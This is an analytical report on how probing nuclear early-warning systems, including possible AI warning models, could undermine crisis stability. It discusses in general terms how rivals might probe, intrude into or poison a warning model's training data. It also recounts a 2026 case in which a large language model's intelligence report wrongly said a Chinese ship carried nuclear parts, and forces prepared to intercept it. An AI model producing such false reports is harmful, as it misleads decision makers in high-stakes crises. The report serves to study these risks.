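# Peacetime Probing of Nuclear Warning Systems and the Risk to Crisis Stability

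## How nuclear attack warning works and what it means to probe it

A nuclear warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and judge whether an attack is under way. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War, and China has since acquired its own. A warning can reach a head of state within minutes of a launch, and some war plans allow that leader to fire nuclear weapons in reply before any enemy warhead has landed. Rivals therefore have reason to wonder how the system would behave. One way to find out is to probe it, which means staging an event in peacetime, such as a launch, a flight near a border, a radio signal or an intrusion into a computer network, and watching the response. The other state might mistake a probe for an attack, or grow so used to probes that it doubts a real alarm.

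### From launch to decision

The engines of a long-range ballistic missile burn for the first few minutes of its flight, and satellites can detect their heat in infrared. The United States watches for that heat with the Space-Based Infrared System. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the system's satellites fly in geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits and observe launches worldwide. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. They measure its position and speed, which computers use to estimate where it will land.

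Infrared sensors and radars go wrong for different reasons. In 1983, sunlight passing through clouds caused a Soviet warning system to report five American missiles (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). The sunlight would not have affected a radar. The United States guards against such errors with dual phenomenology, which means its warning network draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles" before officers tell the president that an attack is under way.

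The fullest public account of the procedure is an instruction that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released in censored form in 2018. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, and cautions that newer rules may have replaced it. ("NUDET" means nuclear detonation.) The procedure has three steps. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using the launch point and direction to work out whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Every step involves a trade-off between doing the job and raising false reports. Strategic Command treats the balance as adjustable,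 but accepts that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

The standard for warning depends on the type of missile. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, commanders want speed and accept more false reports, a policy they call "assured" warning. For missiles that could reach North America, the instruction requires warning to be unambiguous. Hayes objects that information usually arrives degraded, and calls a procedure that assumes otherwise "often misleading if not delusional". The same satellites feed both kinds of warning, so a fault or an intrusion in one could affect the other.

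If the event still looks like an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, assesses it, and the assessment moves up through a series of conferences. The decision then rests with the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the National Security Council first wrote down this policy in 1948.

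Missiles launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. According to an article in War on the Rocks, planners set aside at least five minutes of the half hour for the launch sequence, which leaves 25 to detect and assess the attack, reach the president and make a decision. Setting aside the same five minutes for a submarine-launched missile would leave about ten. Even in the slower case, a later edition of the *Defense Primer* estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose.

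### Launch on warning and crisis stability

The time available matters so much because of launch on warning, the option of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack and before its warheads land. American officials often use "launch under attack" to mean nearly the same thing. The option is attractive because missiles in silos cannot move, the enemy knows where they are, and any that are not launched may be destroyed.

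The first American missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and infrared satellites made launch on warning more feasible in the early 1970s, according to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents. A further collection from the National Security Archive (2019) includes a 1968 history in which Strategic Air Command, then in charge of the bombers and land-based missiles, favoured launch on warning as the answer to Soviet submarine missiles. It also includes a 1975 report from the RAND research organisation, which estimated that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Launch on warning entered official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, despite objections inside the government.

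The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. This gives a president more time and makes retaliation for a false alarm less likely, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, but it means accepting nuclear explosions on American soil if the alarm is real.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains, or thinks it gains, by striking first. Launch on warning both strengthens and weakens it. An attacker has less to gain if it expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive. But the defender now depends on crews and computers to identify an attack correctly within minutes. If the defender suspects that a rival has learned how to blind or deceive its warning system, waiting looks more dangerous and striking early looks more attractive. Probing could therefore damage crisis stability even if nobody mistook a probe for an attack,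 simply by leading one side to believe that the other had learned something useful.

### The warning model and its missing examples

A warning model is a machine-learning program that classifies a warning system's sensor data as attack or not attack. Engineers give it many labelled examples and adjust it until it classifies them correctly, rather than writing its rules by hand. They hope it will then classify new cases correctly too.

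Existing projects aim at narrower versions of this task. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other proposals would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with signatures on file, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. Judging whether an object is a missile is easier than judging whether an attack is under way, and Agahi doubts that software understands political and military context well enough to make the second judgment.

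Data on the harder question are also scarce, because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles. Engineers have to rely on missile tests, space launches and simulations, which are all poor substitutes. A test typically involves one missile or a few, flying from a familiar site towards a test range. Space rockets are headed for orbit, and simulations contain only what their programmers thought to include. A real attack might involve many launches at once, in the middle of a crisis, while the attacker interferes with the sensors.

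Recent regional wars have narrowed the gap a little. Hayes notes that hundreds of missiles may fly in a single day of such a war, compared with six to twenty in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base, the main American ground station for warning satellites. These are real attacks and presumably useful for training, but the model is meant for nuclear attacks between major powers.

Messmer makes a similar point about nuclear decision-making in general. Very little data from nuclear crises exists, and a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misinterpret the signals in a nuclear one. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, lists flawed training data among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk, along with hostile action against the AI systems themselves.

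The owner of a warning model therefore cannot be certain how it would respond to an attack, and a rival knows even less. The rival may have an innocent reason to want to know more, such as finding out whether a new kind of missile test would set off an alarm next door. A state that plans for war might want to know what the model would overlook. Both kinds of state would have some reason to study the model's behaviour, because it is hard to work out from the inside why a neural network (the kind of program behind most modern machine learning) gives the answers it does.

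A rival would probably learn less from probing in peacetime than it would like, because it cannot see what the model reports. At best it sees outward signs, such as changes in radar activity or in the readiness of forces, and human crews and other sensors will already have influenced those. Peacetime behaviour may also be a bad guide to behaviour in a crisis. Under the 2011 instruction, American operators who handle regional missile warning must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, but in a crisis or a war the site commander may cut this to one. The owner can also retrain the model at any time. These are reasons to doubt the value of a probe, but a rival may still try one.

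### What counts as a probe

A probe is a deliberate act, short of attack, meant to reveal how a rival's warning system responds. This purpose separates it from several things that resemble it.

| Act | What its author wants | How it differs from a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | To train its own forces and rehearse its plans | The rival's reaction is a side effect |
| Weapons test | To learn whether its own weapon works | The useful data come from the weapon |
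| Signal of resolve | To make the rival back down | It fails unless the rival notices and understands it |
| Ordinary espionage | To collect information that already exists | The spy hopes for no reaction at all |
| Accident | Nothing | Nobody intended it |

A signal of resolve is the one case in which a state wants to alarm its rival. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) discusses the theory of nuclear brinkmanship, which the strategist Thomas Schelling described as a "competition in risk taking". In brinkmanship, a government deliberately raises the danger of nuclear war in the hope that its opponent will give way first. By contrast, a state that probes a warning system wants information and usually does not want to frighten its opponent.

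Some acts fit more than one row of the table. A navy that holds an exercise may also record which of its neighbour's radars switch on, which makes the exercise partly a probe. Even officials on the same side might disagree about the exercise's purpose.

The larger difficulty is that sensors cannot detect purpose. An infrared satellite detects heat, and a radar measures position and speed. When Norway launched a research rocket in 1995, Russian radars could establish only that its altitude and speed looked like those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). An attacker trying to blind those radars could also have sent a missile along the same path. The readings were accurate, but they were consistent with a scientific experiment, a weapons test, a probe or the start of a war.

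Dual phenomenology guards against a faulty sensor, because two different instruments are unlikely to produce the same false detection. It is not much help here, since a real rocket will appear on both, and the detections may not show why it was launched.

Crews need information from elsewhere to judge the purpose of a launch. The American instruction has a separate category for "domestic" missile events, which covers pre-planned American and Canadian launches and scheduled foreign launches from their test ranges. Crews can set these launches aside because they were told about them beforehand. The same problem arises in computer networks, where an intruder who is copying files may at first look the same as one who is testing the defences or preparing to disable the system.

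### Artificial intelligence in warning today

Public evidence shows a good deal of research and development on warning models, but does not show one in operational service in any nuclear-armed state. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its systems for nuclear command, control and communications. The judgement carries weight because Shanahan is a retired US general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. But it seems to conflict with Northrop Grumman's project, because the Congressional Research Service counts missile warning as part of those systems. The claim is easier to accept about what is in use, or about launch decisions, than about every state's plans. Shanahan does regard AI in related systems, such as intelligence and surveillance, as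 almost certain.

**United States.** American warning is semi-automated, and human operators interpret the incoming data, according to Agahi. Computers were already correlating radar tracks of bombers in the late 1950s. The question of AI comes up now because the Pentagon is replacing much of the equipment, which by some estimates amounts to 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was seeking software to fuse sensor data into a constantly updated picture of those threats. The request, which gave companies until September 24 to respond, describes software the Pentagon would like to have. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly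 taking a back seat" at the department, although work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

Official American policy does not forbid an AI model that advises a warning crew. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. A 2024 defence law states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

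AI outside the warning system can cause trouble too. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on reporting by CNN. No missile sensor was involved, but a false report of this kind could affect how officers interpret an ambiguous launch the next day.

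**China.** The Pentagon says China has infrared satellites, several large radars and a posture it calls "early warning counterstrike", meaning launch on warning. The satellites can reportedly detect a missile about 90 seconds after launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. For *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom read Chinese technical journals on the subject. They found researchers with military ties using AI-assisted methods to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment of whether an object is a ballistic missile. A combined assessment can be faster and less sensitive to noise, but makes it harder to tell whether two independent sensors agreed. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule. They acknowledge that it is hard to be confident about this, and a secretive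 military might well have such a rule and never discuss it in a journal. The papers they cite describe research and do not establish what Chinese crews use.

**Russia.** The public evidence here is older. McDonnell and colleagues, whose research ran from October 2021 to February 2022, report that the Russian military was developing AI for early warning, among other uses. Russian military authors insisted on keeping humans in the loop for nuclear operations and worried that an adversary could attack through the AI systems. Russia also inherited a semi-automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it then found no communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Perimeter was not a warning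 model in the sense used here, because it responded to explosions that had already happened.

In a 2022 statement, Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control over decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the statement does not mention AI.

China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. But the agreement covers the final decision, and a warning model would be used near the start of the process that leads to it.

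There is no publicly documented case of a state probing another state's warning model. This offers little reassurance, because a state that probed a model and a state that caught it doing so would both have strong reasons to keep quiet. There may also have been nothing to probe, since no such model is publicly known to be in service.

### Misreading and discounting

Probing creates two dangers, misreading and discounting. Misreading means mistaking a probe, an exercise or a harmless event for an attack or preparation for one. Discounting means giving an alarm less weight because earlier alarms were false or came from probes. Measures against one tend to worsen the other. A crew that demands more proof before it reports an attack will misread fewer harmless events, but it will also be slower to believe a real attack. If engineers retrained a warning model on a long run of harmless alarms,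 it could also begin to discount new ones.

Nobody has documented the case of most interest, so the evidence has to be indirect. Probability theory can show whether a probe should raise or lower trust in an alarm, and by how much under given assumptions, but it cannot supply those assumptions. Declassified records show what particular leaders and officers believed at the time. Because they all come from crises that did not end in nuclear war, they are a poor basis for estimating how often a crisis would. Warning centre logs cover many more alarms, mostly with technical or natural causes, and are relevant to probing only if crews treat a suspected probe much as they treat a faulty sensor. Experiments and wargames can isolate the effect of a single change, but their participants know that no missiles are coming. Arms control agreements show which confusions governments feared enough to negotiate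 about, though a signature is weak evidence that the remedy works. Almost all of this evidence concerns human crews and older computers, so applying it to a warning model requires a separate argument that the model would err in similar ways.

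## Theory: how a probe changes the meaning of an alarm

An alarm is evidence of an attack, but how much it should change a crew's mind depends on how often attacks happen and how often the alarm goes off without one. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines these rates:

chance of attack given an alarm = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, the chance that an attack begins in a given time window. The hit rate, h, is the chance that an attack sets off the alarm, and f is the chance that something harmless sets it off when there is no attack. The top of the fraction covers alarms due to attacks, and the bottom covers all alarms. The result is a degree of belief, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* defines probability the same way for signals from American radars and satellites.

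Suppose an attack triggers the alarm 99% of the time, harmless causes trigger it in one window out of 10,000, and the chance of an attack in a calm period is 1 in 10 million per window. Over 10 million calm windows, a crew could expect about 1,000 harmless alarms and one attack, which would almost certainly trigger the alarm. Any one alarm would then have about a 0.1% chance of being real.

If the chance of an attack in each window is 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, a million windows would contain 1,000 attacks. Of these, 990 would trigger the alarm, and there would also be about 100 harmless alarms. An alarm now has a 91% chance of being real, although the equipment and the reading are the same as before. Podvig (2025), who studies Russian nuclear forces, judges that a false alarm could be significantly more dangerous in a crisis.

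All these inputs are illustrative. The hit rate hardly matters, since lowering it from 99% to 90% takes the crisis figure only from 91% to 90%. But that figure would fall to about 50% if attacks were ten times rarer or harmless alarms ten times more common. Warning centres can count their false alarms, but nobody has a count of nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate a base rate. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* instead extrapolates to nuclear war from deaths in past wars, none of which involved nuclear missiles.

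### Adding probes

Suppose that a rival starts probing, and that its probes trigger the alarm in one crisis window out of 1,000, ten times as often as all other causes that don't involve an attack. A million crisis windows would still produce 990 alarms from attacks, but about 1,100 from everything else. With these inputs, a crew that knows how often probes occur should discount the alarm and put the chance of an attack at about 47%.

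A crew that does not know about the probes will still believe that an alarm has a 91% chance of meaning an attack. Harmless alarms now arrive eleven times as often, and the crew will misread each one as a probable attack. A careful crew might eventually notice the increase, but a crisis may be too short for that, because even with the probes, harmless alarms would average only about one per 1,000 windows.

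Being able to recognise a probe helps the crew more than knowing how often probes occur. If the rival announced each probe, or the crew could identify it another way, the crew could disregard it and go back to treating other alarms as 91% likely to be real.

A probe may also raise the base rate, because a crew that detects one may conclude that the rival is preparing for war. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by h divided by f, which is 9,900 here, so crisis odds of 1 to 999 become about 10 to 1. If detecting a probe had already multiplied the crisis odds by five, a later alarm would raise them to about 50 to 1, a probability of 98%.

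The 98% figure applies if the crew expects no more probes. If the crew expects them to continue at the same rate, suspicion makes a later alarm more believable while discounting makes it less so, and the figure is 82%. In general, probing makes later alarms more believable only if it raises the odds of an attack by a larger factor than it raises the number of harmless alarms. In this example, the odds would have to rise more than elevenfold.

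| Situation in the crisis | Crew's belief that an alarm is real | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| No probes | 91% | 91% |
| Probes that the crew knows about | 47% | 47% |
| Probes that the crew does not know about | 91% | 47% |
| A detected probe, with no more to come | 98% | 98%, if the fivefold increase is justified |
| A detected probe, with more to come | 82% | 82%, on the same condition |

Whether a factor of five is reasonable depends on how much more often a state probes when it is about to attack than when it is not. If it probes all the time, detecting a probe should hardly change the odds.

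Probes that use real missiles can undo most of the benefit of dual phenomenology. If two sensors fail independently at the rates above, harmless causes will trigger both in only one window out of 100 million. In a calm period, a double alarm then has a 91% chance of being caused by an attack, and in a crisis it almost certainly is. But if the rival's probes involve real missiles and trigger both sensors in one window out of 1,000, a double alarm in the crisis has only about a 50% chance of being caused by an attack, barely more than the 47% for an alarm from a single sensor.

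Cold War warning officers used a cruder form of this reasoning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) compares intelligence about a rival's intentions to the base rate in Bayes' rule. It cites the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Any two were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack. So once intelligence pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor could produce such a report. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a crisis its officers would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

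Under such a rule, officers could count one probe as two independent pieces of evidence, first as intelligence about hostile intent and then as a sensor reading. They would then overestimate the danger.

### From belief to action

A leader still has to decide how likely an attack must be before acting on it. One approach is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Schelling (1980) states the rule in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A state should hold back as long as the odds of an attack are lower than the harm from striking by mistake divided by the harm from mistakenly failing to strike. The threshold is a 50% probability of attack if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 95% if striking by mistake is nineteen times worse.

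A leader with a threshold of 50% would launch at 91% but wait at 47%, so discounting changes the decision. With a threshold of 95%, the leader would wait in either case, but a detected probe could lead to a launch by raising the figure from 91% to 98%. For a cautious leader, the suspicion that a probe arouses is therefore a greater danger than discounting.

No government has published a numerical threshold, and a president woken at night would probably not think in these terms. But the comparison helps explain why it matters whether nuclear forces can survive an attack. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued for such forces partly because of the danger of false alarms. If enough missiles on submarines would survive, a leader loses less by waiting and can set a higher threshold for launching.

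Lesser responses have lower thresholds. Officers may call a conference or prepare bombers for take-off on weak evidence, since a mistake does little harm. But the rival may see the bombers being prepared and wonder why.

Crews and engineers also set a threshold for the alarm itself, which involves the same trade-off between missed attacks and false reports. Schelling gives the example of a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Better equipment can reduce both errors at once, while changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

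Suppose that after a run of false alarms, engineers raise the threshold, so that harmless alarms become ten times rarer but the hit rate falls from 99% to 90%. Without probes, an alarm in the crisis has a 99% chance of being real, up from 91%. But the system misses one attack in ten instead of one in a hundred, so the absence of an alarm is less reassuring. Designers of a warning model would face the same choice when deciding how high a score should count as an attack.

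People may raise their thresholds without meaning to. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Marsh (1985) reasoned that once decision makers had judged one alarm to be false, a second alarm would merely support the view that the system had failed. This is sound if faults tend to cluster, but a real attack would also produce a series of alarms. A crew that followed Marsh's reasoning might dismiss an attack because it came soon after a fault.

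### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The calculations so far treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each side also reacts to the other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides' fears could reinforce each other until one side attacked, even though both preferred peace. His example is a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

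Schelling first argued that rational players would not fall into such a spiral. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If this chance is 20% on both sides, each expects 0.64 from holding back and 0.4 from attacking, so both hold back. If it is 80% for one side, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. Both sides attack whenever either side's chance is above 50%, but if both chances are below 50%, the two sides' fears do not add to the danger.

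Schelling then showed how an imperfect warning system could bring the spiral back. A state that becomes more afraid of an attack may lower its threshold to miss fewer attacks, which makes it more likely to strike because of a false alarm. Its rival, now in more danger, has reason to lower its own threshold. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments may settle down or keep growing. Each step is rational, but both sides end up worse off. Under some conditions, they would even be better off if neither had a warning system.

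An agreement to raise both thresholds would help, but it would be hard to enforce. A threshold consists largely of rules for future decisions, such as how long a crew will wait, and an inspector cannot see these rules by looking at a radar. A probe might reveal something about them. The probing state could relax if the rival's crews were cautious, but it would have a reason to lower its own threshold if they reacted quickly. In the simplest version of Schelling's spiral, each side observes the other's settings and adjusts to them, so probing could supply the information that drives the spiral. The spiral can occur without probing, however, because Schelling found that two sides who could only guess at each other's settings might reach the same outcome.

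Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with the idea that a mischievous outsider might provoke a war between two rivals through an act whose source was unclear. A third state's probe could do the same by accident if the victim blamed its rival.

Reciprocal fear may not often lead to war. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (Reiter 1995) found only three wars between states since 1816 that began because one side expected an imminent attack. Fear of being struck first may more often make governments careful. But none of these three wars began because of a missile warning, and leaders with minutes to decide may behave differently from leaders with days. The spiral is best seen as a possibility under particular conditions, most importantly short decision times and vulnerable forces.

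### Limited probes and imagined plans

Political scientists have studied a related kind of probing, in which a state tests its opponent's will. Alexander George and Richard Smoke called it the "limited probe" in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974). A challenger is unsure whether its opponent will defend something, such as an outlying island. It makes a small move that it can reverse or expand, and watches the response. It believes it can calculate and control the risks, and withdraw with little loss if the opponent stands firm.

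A state might find probing a warning system attractive for the same reasons. But the challenger keeps control only if the opponent has time to respond in stages. A state that shells an island can stop after a day, but a missile launch leaves the other side only minutes to react. The state that launched it may not learn that it caused alarm until the flight is over.

George and Smoke's method is also limited because they worked from case studies of crises, in which deterrence was already in trouble. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989) that this selection leaves out the cases where deterrence worked so well that no crisis occurred. The case studies can show why a government might try a limited probe and how it might unfold, but not how often limited probes go wrong.

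The target of a probe may also see it as part of a larger plan. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see their rivals as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are, so blunders and coincidences can look deliberate. A navy might hold an exercise in the same week that an intelligence agency broke into a foreign network, with neither knowing what the other was doing. Analysts in the target country could interpret the two events together as preparations for war.

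Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* describes an incident that fits this pattern. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American officials received reports that unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, that a hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria, that a British bomber had been shot down there, and that a Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the events might trigger NATO's operations plan, which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

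The jets were a flock of swans. The fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, who was returning from Moscow. The bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. Bracken argues that officials took the timing as evidence that the events were related.

If four events are each rare and unrelated, they are unlikely to happen on the same night, so a common cause becomes more plausible when such events coincide. But in a crisis, more forces are moving and more people are watching for threats, so alarming reports of every kind become more common. An analyst who ignores this will overestimate the odds of an attack. A probe could add another alarming report.

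Governments also make the opposite mistake. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had many separate signs of Japanese intentions before the attack and failed to connect them. An analyst who heeds Jervis's warning should look for separate explanations, but may not find any. The Suez incident is also weak evidence of how dangerous the tendency is, since the reports did not lead to war.

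### Espionage that looks like preparation for attack

Ben Buchanan explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) why the victim of a network intrusion may be unable to tell espionage from preparation for an attack. A state may break into a rival's networks defensively, for example to learn what attacks the rival is planning. But the access it uses to copy files may also let it do damage later. A serious attack on a network can take months to prepare, so a state that wants the option in wartime has to break in during peacetime.

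James Acton applied this reasoning to nuclear forces. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he pointed out that some warning satellites and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a state that interfered with them to gain an advantage in a conventional war could appear to be preparing for a nuclear strike. In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), he argued that a government might mistake espionage in its nuclear command networks for an attack on them. He added that malware might spread to those networks by accident, and that the victim might blame the wrong state.

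An intrusion could do harm even if the warning system's owner correctly judged that no attack was planned, because it would cast doubt on the system. In the crisis example, when a system with a 99% hit rate is silent, the chance that an attack is under way is about 1 in 100,000. If the owner suspected an intruder of lowering the hit rate to 50%, that chance would rise to about 1 in 2,000. The owner might also stop trusting alarms, for fear that the intruder had planted them. Intrusion into a warning model's training data would be particularly troubling, since the owner might struggle to establish what had changed.

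The main objection to Buchanan and Acton's argument is that states regularly discover foreign spies in their networks and do not go to war over it. By Bayes' rule, if a rival would spy on a network whether or not it planned to attack, finding its spies there should hardly change the odds of an attack. The argument is therefore weaker for routine peacetime espionage and stronger for an intrusion that a government discovers in its nuclear warning network during a crisis. There is no public record of such a crisis case, so the lack of escalation in ordinary cases is only limited reassurance.

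### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to estimate how often false alarms might lead to nuclear war, and Marsh's thesis shows how much the answer depends on the rule for launching. NORAD had held six threat assessment conferences, in which senior officers evaluate a possible attack. Marsh counted this as about one a year. Marsh estimated that if a president would launch on a warning from one type of sensor, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year. If the president required two types, both would have to raise false alarms within 27 minutes of each other, and the expected wait would be at least 19,467 years.

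The second figure is far too precise, and it is valid only if false alarms in the two types of sensor are unrelated. A probe with a real missile would make them related. Marsh acknowledges that sabotage would shorten the wait.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from alarm to launch during a crisis. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless those leaders adopted launch on warning. Assuming launch on warning, the researchers used NORAD's records to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises, though a leader might still decide not to launch.

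Marsh had criticised an earlier model by two of the three, Sennott and Crissey. Their model counted every conference to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, and it treated retaliation as automatic if officers could not resolve the alarm in time. Marsh replied that people remain involved at every stage and can stop the process.

Barrett and colleagues built a fuller model that covers both the United States and Russia, in calm periods as well as crises. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accidental launch. For each type of alarm, they multiply its yearly rate by the chance that officers treat it as serious and by the chance that a leader then launches. They add the results to get x, the total yearly rate of mistaken launches. If alarms arrive randomly and independently, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

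One branch of the tree covers minor alarms that officers fail to resolve before time runs out, which Barrett and colleagues treat as serious only in a crisis. In the appendix, they put the average time to resolve a minor alarm at around three and a half minutes. With their central figures, American officers would have about 20 minutes if the apparent threat came from land-based missiles, and would fail to resolve about 0.3% of alarms in time. If it came from submarines, they would have just over three minutes and would fail about 40% of the time.

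Barrett and colleagues estimate a mean 2% chance per year that the United States or Russia launches by mistake, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. They attribute about half of this risk to crises, even though their assumptions imply that crises take up less than 0.2% of the time. Moving both countries' missile submarines away from each other's coasts would give leaders longer to decide and cut the median estimate from 0.9% to 0.3%.

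The share of the risk that comes from calm periods is uncertain. To estimate how often a leader would launch on a serious false alarm in calm times, the researchers had only one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. They started by treating every probability as equally likely and then adjusted for this case, which still leaves an average chance of one in three. Assuming that leaders are far more careful would give a much lower figure. If launches in calm times are impossible, the mean estimate of the total risk falls to 1%. Bracken considers war from a single peacetime failure very unlikely because the system contains so many checks.

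History cannot settle the matter because, by the researchers' own calculation, 37 years without an accidental war would justify rejecting only estimates of its probability above about 8% a year. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, supports this kind of analysis but acknowledges significant challenges in transferring it from engineering to nuclear deterrence. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, present a broader model but do not estimate the total probability.

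None of these models includes peacetime probes, but Barrett and colleagues do include one deliberate act that could resemble an attack, nuclear terrorism. Probes could be added in the same way, as another type of alarm with its own rate. Serious alarms averaged less than one a year in the American data, so one probe a year that reached the same level would more than double the total.

An extra term would not capture all the effects of probing. Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms occur at random and that terrorists do not time their attacks to coincide with a crisis. But a state chooses when to probe, and it may most want to know how a rival's warning system behaves when relations are bad. Probes could also make a crisis more likely, or change how leaders respond to other alarms.

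The model has a built-in bias towards discounting alarms. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that officers will pass a serious alarm up to the president from the number of earlier alarms they did not pass up, so each dismissed alarm lowers the estimate for the next one. Adding probes that ended harmlessly would therefore make each new alarm look less dangerous in the model, even if the probes had made the officers more suspicious.

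## Deliberate probing of warning systems: the documented cases

From February 1981 into 1983, American aircraft and warships repeatedly approached Soviet borders in ways that made Soviet defences react. These operations are the closest documented analogue to probing a warning model. But the radars that switched on were for detecting aircraft, and other sensors were for detecting ships. A bomber or a fleet can take hours to arrive, so Soviet officers had more time to think than a crew that detects incoming missiles.

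### Flights, fleets and their aims

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) is the main public account of US probing of Soviet warning systems. Fischer, a historian at the CIA, describes the operations as psychological warfare known only to a small circle in the White House and the Pentagon. General Jack Chain, a former head of Strategic Air Command, recalled that bombers sometimes flew over the North Pole and Soviet radars switched on. At other times fighter-bombers approached the Asian or European edges of the Soviet Union. In busy periods there were several operations a week, at irregular intervals. They stopped abruptly and began again a few weeks later. William Schneider, a former State Department official, described squadrons that flew straight at Soviet airspace until more radars came on and Soviet units went on alert, then turned back at the last moment.

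American officials hoped the first flights would discourage Moscow from using force in Poland, where the Solidarity movement was challenging the communist government. They also wanted to keep Soviet leaders guessing about what might come next and to find gaps in Soviet early warning. Only the search for gaps counts as probing, and the other aims are closer to intimidation. The Americans varied the timing partly to make the flights more unsettling, so a probe that wasn't meant to unsettle might cause less alarm than these flights did.

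The U.S. Navy played a large part in this probing. In August and September 1981, 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships, led by the carrier *Eisenhower*, passed undetected between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The ships kept radio silence, jammed radars and sent out false radar signals, and a Soviet satellite launched to find them failed. Soviet reconnaissance planes later identified the ships but could not track them, and Navy fighters flew a mock attack on the planes as they refuelled in the air. A cruiser and three other ships then sailed into the Barents Sea and stayed for nine days near the Kola Peninsula, an important Soviet military region.

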